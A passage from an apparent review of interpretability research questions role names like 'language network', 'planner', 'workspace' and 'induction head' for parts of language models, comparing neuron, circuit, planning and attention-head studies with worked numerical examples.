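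Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most harm. Zeroing a unit whose activity is already close to zero should change very little, so the ranking may not have measured what it was supposed to. On questions about theory of mind, removing the units selected with sums did more harm than removing those selected with stories about beliefs.

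These results show that a localiser can select units that respond differently to two sets of texts without selecting the units that the ability being studied depends on. The language localiser could still work, since it compares different texts and twenty stories may have been too few. The role label "language network" comes from the texts that researchers used to find the units, much as "medical expert" came from the passages that expert 12 processed.

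### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. They chose five formal tasks: making verbs agree with their subjects, choosing "he" or "she", using words like "ever" only where grammar allows them, naming categories (a rose is a type of flower), and forming plurals of invented words (one trult, two trults). Their five functional tasks included naming capital cities, tracking which object is in which box, and choosing a later end year for a war that began in 1842.

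They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they estimated how much each connection between two components affected the answer, and kept the most influential connections until the resulting circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Everything outside the circuit received activity from a corrupted input, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". They measured the recovery as

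faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. If the full model scores 0.8 on "The keys on the cabinet" and −0.8 on the corrupted input, a circuit that scores 0.56 has a faithfulness of (0.56 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85.

Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, hardly more than the 0.11 between a formal circuit and a functional one. If the models had a single part for formal language, the five formal circuits should have been largely the same.

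Differences in circuit size account for some of the low figures. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections, while the one for recalling an object's colour contained 3%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24. But two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.006, so the circuits for different tasks do have a good deal in common.

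Much of what the circuits share is in the feed-forward blocks. Every circuit included all of these blocks, and the shared connections ran through the full depth of the models, forming what Hanna and colleagues call a backbone. When they left it out, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They also tried two tasks without ordinary language, symbolic arithmetic and repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, so the sharing isn't simply a result of posing the functional tasks in English.

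A second test gave a different result. Hanna and colleagues measured how faithful the circuit for one task was on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one, depending on which task's circuit they used. When they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks formed their own group. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or neurons instead of connections.

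Two circuits can have low overlap and still share abilities, because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits of 100 connections that share only 10 have an overlap of 10/190, or about 0.05. If those 10 account for most of each circuit's performance, each may still perform some of the other's task.

But a median of 0.11 is very low. In the example with the keys, a circuit with that faithfulness would score −0.62, so it would still make "is" much more likely than "are". The formal circuits have more in common with one another than with the functional ones, but a typical one can't perform another's task.

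### Neurons for 46 tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report a much sharper division. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. Each of these four domains corresponds to a network in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

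Every item came in two versions with different answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Han and colleagues gave each feed-forward neuron a score:

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activity rose slightly. A neuron with activity 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key" distinguishes the two, but if its gradient is zero, the difference doesn't affect the verb and the neuron scores 0. If its gradient is 0.1, it scores 0.15.

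The top 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. About two thirds of the same-domain pairs are pairs of formal reasoning tasks, so the 12.9% mostly describes arithmetic, logic and code. The average overlap was 9.9% between two language tasks and 1.0% between a language task and a task from another domain.

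In the smallest model, each list has 1,311 neurons. Given the average overlaps, two language tasks would share about 236 of them, and a language task would share about 26 with a task from another domain. Two random lists would share one or two. The lists for language tasks are clearly related, but more than 80% of the neurons on one language task's list would not be on another's.

Han and colleagues then took the neurons listed for one task and, during a second task, replaced their activity with their activity on the alternative version of that second task. Replacing the activity of neurons from a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points on average, and on tasks in other domains by less than half a point. Neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.38 points.

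The method helps to produce this contrast, so the evidence for parts that serve only language is weaker than it looks. Suppose the second task is "132 − 129 =" and its alternative is "130 − 129 =". The grammar is identical, so a neuron that responds only to grammar will have nearly the same activity on both, and swapping one value for the other will change almost nothing. This is the usual limitation of activation patching.

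In one of the models, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero, which removes even the information that both versions share. Zeroing language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The ratio between the two drops was about 12, down from about 49, so the neurons were still selective under this fairer test, but less so.

The choice of tasks probably also raises the overlap. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, and three of those five are versions of the same task, choosing a noun to go with "this" or "these". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found in seven models that agreement with verbs, with determiners such as "this", and with words like "herself" all depend on some of the same units. A less repetitive set of tasks might give an overlap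 below 9.9% and show whether the shared neurons handle language in general or mainly agreement.

Tasks in the same domain might also share neurons because they use similar words. Han and colleagues compared the prompts using several measures of meaning, and none grouped the tasks into the four domains as accurately as the neurons did. Domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the estimated effect was only about a third as large with the best measure of sentence meaning as with some of the simpler measures. At least part of the division may therefore reflect what the texts are about.

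### How two careful studies can disagree

The studies' overlap figures differ less for grammar than for everything else. In the earlier study, grammatical tasks overlapped more with each other and far more with reasoning tasks.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5, with 2 to 8 billion parameters | 6, with 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Main units | connections between components | feed-forward neurons |
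| Where they looked | whole paths from input to output | the last token of the prompt |
| Units kept | enough to recover 85% of performance | top 0.1% |
| Language tasks | 5, of which 2 test agreement | 8, of which 5 test agreement |
| Overlap between language tasks | 0.15 (median) | 0.099 (mean) |
| Overlap between language and other tasks | 0.11 (median) | 0.010 (mean) |

A circuit has to include whatever carries information from the input to the answer, including early steps that many tasks need. Han and colleagues ignored attention heads and scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, when the model had already processed much of the input. Their method therefore finds neurons that help select "is" or "are", but can miss the ones that detected the subject several words earlier.

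Even "neuron" means something different in the two studies. For Han and colleagues it is an entry in the long list inside a feed-forward block, and for Hanna and colleagues it is an entry in the shorter output that a component adds to the residual stream. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from neurons had low overlap for nearly all tasks, so using neurons isn't enough to produce a division between language and reasoning.

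The threshold may matter most. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with longer lists of neurons:

| Neurons listed for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The figures for the top 5% are close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks, and both pairs have a ratio of about 1.4. The match is partly luck, because the units differ and the top 5% figures cover all four domains. Still, the trend suggests how both studies could be right. The few neurons with the largest effects on agreement may do little for arithmetic, while the many others needed for agreement are used widely in the model. Ablating more neurons also does more general damage. When Han and colleagues ablated the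 top 5% in one model, accuracy in other domains fell by about 17 points, compared with 2 points for the top 0.1%.

Larger models may also be more specialised, as Han and colleagues' smallest model is three times the size of Hanna and colleagues' largest. But size made no obvious difference among Han and colleagues' six models. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 in the model with 24 billion parameters, 5.9 in one with 32 billion and 4.3 in the one with 123 billion.

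In GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters, the language tasks stood apart from the rest, but the three reasoning domains did not separate properly. GPT-2 does well on the language tasks and fails nearly all the others, so the division may only be between tasks it can do and tasks it can't. The natural next experiment would be to run both methods on the same tasks in the same models.

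### Neurons for particular languages

Other researchers look for neurons that serve only one language, such as Chinese. These would be a different kind of specialist from the brain's language network, which responds in a similar way to all the languages a person knows. Han and colleagues' examples are in English, so their language neurons could be specialists in English or in language generally.

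*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared two ways of choosing language-specific neurons in Llama 2 7B. LAPE, an earlier method, picks neurons that are active mainly on text in one language. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons it picked changed the model's score on a Vietnamese reading test only slightly, from 37% to 38%. Le and Li's method traces the model's output back to the neurons that contributed to it. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons it found cut the score to 22%, about what guessing would give.

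Le and Li describe such neurons as selective but not exclusive, which may overstate their selectivity. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons also cut the score on an English exam from 46% to 35% and on a Chinese exam from 35% to 28%. The exams have four options per question, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in English. The Chinese neurons were even less selective. Zeroing them lowered the Chinese score by less than 2 points and the Vietnamese score by nearly 4, and zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered the Chinese score by more.

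Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found much cleaner divisions in three other models. They compared neurons' average activity on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, selected the 2% most active on each relative to the others, and zeroed one set at a time. This made predictions far worse on the matching kind of text. On the other kinds, predictions were on average no worse than after zeroing random neurons. Any two sets shared almost no neurons.

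Differences in testing may explain why one set of neurons barely mattered while the other mattered a great deal, even though LAPE and Armstrong and colleagues both select neurons by activity. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, whereas Le and Li used multiple-choice exams. A model that can no longer write Chinese characters might still be able to pick the correct answer. In Armstrong and colleagues' models, the Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the last layers, where a network prepares its output, so they may help to produce words in a language more than to understand it.

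In the same study, Armstrong and colleagues compared academic subjects instead of languages. A classifier could identify the subject from the model's activity more than 85% of the time, but none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity in any one of the four subject groups. The activity therefore carried information about the subject even though no neuron served only one subject. The researchers conclude that training separates languages because languages use different tokens, while biology and physics papers share most of their words.

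Neurons for a language can also matter for other things. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the English neurons lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 13 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing the neurons for computer code lowered it by 24 points, even though the problems are in English. In the other two models, zeroing the English neurons made little difference to mathematics, so what these neurons do apparently depends on the model.

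Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked how far results like these generalise. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they ranked neurons by activity multiplied by gradient, zeroed the top ones for Chinese or English, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting sentences in each language. They defined selectivity as

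selectivity = harm to the intended language − harm to the other language

Chinese neurons were significantly selective in all 17 models, but English neurons were selective in only five. Only those five models therefore showed a double dissociation, in which disabling each set of neurons mainly harms performance in its own language.

One possible reason is that models also use English neurons for other languages. Armstrong and colleagues cite Wendler and colleagues, who found that in their middle layers, language models convert text in other languages into something close to their internal representation of English, then convert it back at the end. Damage to English neurons would then also harm a model's Chinese, while damage to the neurons that convert text into Chinese would not affect its English.

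But Wu and colleagues found that even the contrast between the two languages depends on the ranking. When they ranked neurons in nine models by activity alone, English neurons were selective in seven models and Chinese neurons were also selective in seven. A researcher who used only one ranking could have reported that Chinese has its own neurons and English usually doesn't, or that both usually do, depending on the ranking.

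Wu and colleagues do find that the selectivities for Chinese and English add up to more than zero in all 17 models. But the sum can be positive even when one selectivity is negative, as in Llama-3.1-70B, where the selectivity was 8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English. The negative estimate suggests that zeroing the "English neurons" harmed Chinese more than English, although the difference was not statistically significant.

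### If the strongest results hold

If future studies confirm Han and colleagues' results with more varied tasks and a fairer form of ablation, they will have shown that some neurons have large effects on grammatical choices and almost none on reasoning. That would be an important discovery and would justify saying that these neurons serve language, though "linguist" would still be the wrong word for them.

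Language neurons seem to have more to do with choosing the right form of the next word than with understanding text, though a linguist can do both. When Han and colleagues set these neurons to zero in one model, the model did about as well as before on reasoning tasks, even though many of the tasks were written as English sentences and some of the sums were spelled out in words. If those neurons did all of the model's language processing, it could not have understood the questions. The more selective the neurons turn out to be, the less of the model's understanding of language they can account for.

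Han and colleagues found a separate list of neurons for each task, rather than the single specialist the name suggests. The neurons on each list are scattered over many layers, and the researchers chose how long the list would be. Most neurons on one list are not on another. Ablating the neurons for one language task left most answers on the other language tasks correct, so much of the grammatical processing must happen elsewhere.

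The experiments also don't show general knowledge of language. Most of the tasks test whether a model gets one word right in a short English sentence, and none of the language tasks involves following a conversation or understanding a metaphor. A linguist could also explain why "The keys on the cabinet" needs "are". The neurons help the model choose "are", but we can't tell from experiments that measure only the choice whether they apply a general rule about subjects and verbs or a collection of patterns that usually give the same answer.

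## Parts said to be architects or planners

A human architect has a design before the building exists, the design affects what the builders do first, and the builders follow her instructions. To be called an architect, a part of a model would have to represent output the model hasn't written yet, shape the words leading up to that output, and direct other parts. A model can choose between "is" and "are" using only the earlier subject, but it may have to prepare several words ahead to end a line of verse with a rhyme.

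A representation of future output is, by itself, weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. They say that a model plans only if its internal representation of a word causes it to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning).

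For example, a model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This still isn't backward planning, because the model could predict the word in between, "is", without representing "Austin".

### A couplet about a carrot

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

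To find where "rabbit" came from, researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks that does roughly the same calculations with 30 million features, few of them active at once. They traced the word to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at the end of "grab it" activated features for that rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

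This tracing describes the substitute, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended in "habit", and the words before it changed to fit. They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

Finally, they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

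The 70% is how often the intervention succeeded, not how often Claude plans. The intervention shows that a word placed at the line break can influence a whole line. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude had placed such a word there by itself in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude may have improvised, or the substitute may have had no feature for the planned word. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude can plan a line, but weak evidence about how often it does.

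It also didn't find a part dedicated to planning. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, including misspellings. It serves as a plan here only because it is active at the line break.

### Planning and improvising in other models

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) concluded that it had improvised. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a later word, and if suppressing it early changes the next word, changes something in between and removes the later word. No feature passed this test. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word.

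On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. One problem required sorting a list by the second element of each item, which Python numbers 1. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close a bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its test.

Another of their examples suggests that the test is too easy to pass. The model wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 for the n-th tetrahedral number, and the researchers traced a plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. If the prompt asked the model to "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the feature couldn't reflect what was to be found, because a transformer's processing of a word can't draw on later words. The feature may have affected the program, but it could hardly have been a plan for this formula.

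*Where's the Plan?* tested whether models use the information that probes can read from their state at the line break. In the largest Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from this state. The researchers then replaced it with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line end in the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, although they used only five pairs of poems and the rate ranged from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, as a model would if it were improvising the rhyme.

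Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models in *What's the Plan?* and reached a very different conclusion, calling planning "a universal mechanism" present even in models with 1 billion parameters. They added a vector to the model's state at the end of the first line to steer it towards another rhyme. In most models, this worked well only at the last word of that line, where it is almost the same as changing the word to rhyme with, so a model that was improvising would follow the new rhyme too.

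Their better evidence comes from deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model complete the second line. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in that line had helped to prepare for it. But the preparation may cover only a few words. When they steered one model from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

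Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning when they steered Qwen-3 models toward a new rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both its original line and the line it had written under steering, and had the model finish each one while still steering it. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the earlier words that steering had changed didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

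A difference between the tests could explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the steering before asking the model to finish the line, while Hanna and Ameisen left it on. Strong steering towards a rhyme could hide a small contribution from the wording.

The clearest planning in Qwen-3 covers a single word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model gets most such cases of "an" right, while the smallest models always produce "a". Setting the features for "accountant" to zero makes "an" less likely, and boosting them makes it more likely. This effect depends partly on later steps, rather than only on the "accountant" features directly raising the score of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen prevented other features from responding, boosting no longer reliably made "an" more likely.

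Knowing the coming word isn't enough. Some smaller models can work out that one dog is left and still write "there are 1 dog".

| Model and task | Is the word or rhyme active in advance? | Does it prepare the words before it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | in about half of the poems | yes, in the examples tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet | no | no |
| Gemma-2-2B, short programs | sometimes | sometimes |
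| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | yes, at the line break | yes, according to Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen-3 models, couplets | yes, at the end of the first line | studies disagree |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | yes | yes, one word ahead |

### Does any part direct the others?

In Gemma-3-27B, a few attention heads carry information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break, but none of them could be the architect by itself. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the last word did almost nothing. Patching five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples.

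Maar and colleagues found two attention heads with a similar function in Gemma2 9B. In four couplets, patching both heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the output mainly near the end, where later feed-forward blocks turn the rhyme into particular words. When the model answered questions, these heads contributed little and another head contributed more.

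Hanna and Ameisen also think models acquire planning piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for separate tasks. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some models plan in some tasks, but no experiment here found a component that directs the others. One set of features represents the word, several heads copy information about it, and other components use that information, so the evidence doesn't support calling any component the planner.

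### A shared workspace

A planned word is useful only if later components can read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper published by Anthropic in July 2026, proposes that Claude models keep such information in a shared format. The researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at each layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

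J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

Multiplying a state by J and then by the unembedding matrix gives, after some rescaling, a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state tends to make the model write, now or later. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer.

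One prompt called for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method also found a planned rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

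The most informative test used passages in Spanish. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently has more than one representation of the language, and uses the one in the J-space only for some tasks.

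Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the prompts with a hidden step to almost zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams or judgements about grammar. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

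Some of the evidence for a workspace is partly a result of the method. The researchers report that feed-forward blocks amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. But they defined these directions by their effect on the final layer, so they were likely to select ones that later layers amplify. The Spanish result is harder to explain this way, because the same swap changed some answers but did not change the continuation.

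"Workspace" comes from a theory of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who work on the theory, explain that it starts from specialised and largely independent processors for abilities such as vision, language and movement, which share information through the workspace. They call the Anthropic result a landmark. The experiments support something like a workspace in Claude, but they didn't identify any such processors. A reader who takes the name literally might assume that the model has them.

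The term "workspace" adds a useful hypothesis, that many components can read the same representation. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers produced the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. "Workspace" is also a weaker claim than "architect" or "controller", because it describes something that components use rather than something that directs them. The researchers don't yet know what causes a representation to enter the workspace.

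The word is also associated with consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), written for general readers, begins by contrasting the brain's control of posture and breathing with thoughts that are "consciously accessible". The paper itself takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. The blog post *J-Space* warns that it would be premature to call the model's route for reports and reasoning "conscious".

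### Stages of work

Other accounts assign roles to whole groups of layers. Lad and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models work in four stages, which join word fragments into words, build up features, assemble candidate predictions and sharpen the final one. The workspace paper divides the model into "sensory" layers in roughly the first third, "workspace" layers in the middle and "motor" layers at the end.

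The name "motor" has better support than "sensory". In the "motor" layers, the highest-scoring words increasingly match the token the model is about to write. The "sensory" layers are mainly those where the method finds little readable content, and the researchers acknowledge that it may just fail there. They also say that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that measuring only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

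One experiment suggests that the model's processing changes about 38% of the way through its layers. The researchers gave the model a blend of two countries' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and varied the proportions. In early layers, the model's state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement didn't use the J-space, so it is independent evidence for a boundary.

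Layers after the same boundary can carry out different steps of a task. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the scores about 71% of the way through the layers, and 42 did so roughly eight percentage points later. Both steps took place in the "workspace" layers.

Averaging across inputs can also place a step at a layer where it never happens. Suppose a model determines what a pronoun refers to at layer 10 in 70% of sentences and at layer 30 in the rest. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16. Tenney and colleagues' averages for BERT had a similar problem, because individual sentences could be processed out of the usual order.

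Lad and colleagues found that deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours often reduced accuracy surprisingly little, and the experiments that compared layers to painters gave similar results for the middle of the model. These results fit better with many layers making overlapping changes to a shared state than with an assembly line where each stage is a worker, since removing or reordering layers should then usually ruin the result. It is therefore safer to treat a stage as a description of what usually happens at some depth than as the name of a part that does it.

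## Role names for attention heads

Names for attention heads often start from better evidence than names for experts or planners. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" introduced the term "induction head" and also showed, in a very small model, what the head compares, where it attends and what it adds to the residual stream. Attention heads therefore show how well a role label based on good research holds up.

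### How an induction head repeats a phrase

An induction head continues text that repeats itself, such as ABABA, with the help of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The previous-token head copies information about the first "cat" into the state at "sat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses this information to attend to "sat" and raises the score of "sat" as the next word.

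The steps don't depend on the particular words, so the mechanism also works on random tokens. The name comes from inductive reasoning. Because "sat" followed "cat" before, it will probably do so again.

### One name, two definitions

Olsson and colleagues had traced this mechanism in models with two layers of attention and no feed-forward blocks. Analysing the weights of larger models is much harder, so in 2022 they redefined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). This definition left open whether such heads work like the ones in small models, and most of their evidence for large models was correlational.

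Many later researchers use only the prefix-matching half. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take 50 random tokens r_1 to r_50, repeat them as r′_1 to r′_50, and calculate

induction score = average attention from r′_i to r_(i+1)

For example, the second copy of token 17 should attend to the first copy of token 18. A head that always puts 90% of its attention on the right token scores 0.9. The score doesn't show what the head writes or which earlier head made the match possible.

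*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that prefix matching is enough to identify induction heads, and reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3. But a head that scores 0.3 puts 70% of its attention elsewhere, even on text designed to bring out the behaviour. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that researchers should in principle identify induction heads "mechanistically", but by this it means showing prefix matching and copying, which is the behavioural definition. It then selects the 50 heads that score highest on prefix matching alone, so it would find 50 induction heads in any model with enough heads.

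Two heads with the same label can respond to different things, and they may not share the mechanism known from small models. Head 5.1 in GPT-2 small (head 1 in layer 5, counting from zero) and head 5.5 are both induction heads. According to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), head 5.5 mainly continues a sequence after a single matching token, while head 5.1 specialises in matches of two or more. A previous-token head that supplies only one token can't explain the longer matches. Barez and colleagues note that the induction mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and feed-forward blocks.

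The label has also led researchers to credit these heads with too much. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested both kinds in 12 models. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores made the models worse at learning from examples, but some of these heads were also function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as capitalising each word. When they kept the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Induction heads still mattered more for the 500th-token measure,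 so the claim that they drive in-context learning may be true only in Olsson and colleagues' sense of the term.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to raise induction scores directly by adding snippets of 20 random tokens, each repeated once in the same order, to the training data. These snippets are almost the same as the test's text. The scores rose, but the models didn't become consistently better at learning from examples. Removing the top induction heads did the most relative harm in models trained only on natural text, where induction activity had been weaker. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on a head.

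### Twenty-six heads and one sentence

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" in more than 99% of sentences like this. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the preference to 26 of its 144 heads. (This group wrote neither of the Wang papers on experts.) They worked backwards from the output, replacing a head's activity with its activity on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes to later components. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

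| Class | Heads | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | at the second "John", attend to "went" and write the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | at the final "to", attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
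| Name movers | 3 | at the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | at the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | mostly raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

These 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

"Name mover" is the role name with the best evidence. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

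The induction heads behave less as their name suggests. "Went" followed "John" the first time, so they should make the model more likely to write "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, however, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Replacing the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with their output on a sentence with different names in the same positions changed almost nothing, while patching in output with altered position information removed most of the preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the original description of induction heads and that they don't know how it works. Yet two of the four induction heads passed the tests for both prefix matching and copying on random tokens.

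The "S" in "S-inhibition heads" stands for "subject", but that label is also doubtful. The heads seem to respond to repeated names, and in the original sentences the repeated name was always the subject. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names appeared twice. The heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

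Even "name" in "name mover" may be too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that, in the larger GPT-2 medium, part of the circuit containing these heads is a more general procedure for copying from a list of options, and it calls them simply "mover heads".

The name mover label also leaves out other heads that can copy names. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used only the weights of GPT-2 small to work out what each head would write. It classified all three name movers as name copiers, along with 21 other heads, including six known backups. At least 24 heads can therefore copy a name, and the three name movers stand out because they attend to the right name in these sentences.

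### From negative name mover to copy suppression

The negative name movers were puzzling because they make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges the prediction, reducing the penalty when the model is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller explanation, based on studying one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared, so the head lowers its score too, even though "Mary" is the right answer. Across ordinary text, such copies are wrong often enough that the head improves the model's predictions.

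To find out how much of the head this explains, the researchers removed everything it does except copy suppression. They measured the change in the model's predictions as a divergence D, which is zero when nothing changes:

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head removed)

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. For example, if removing the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the share would be 77%.

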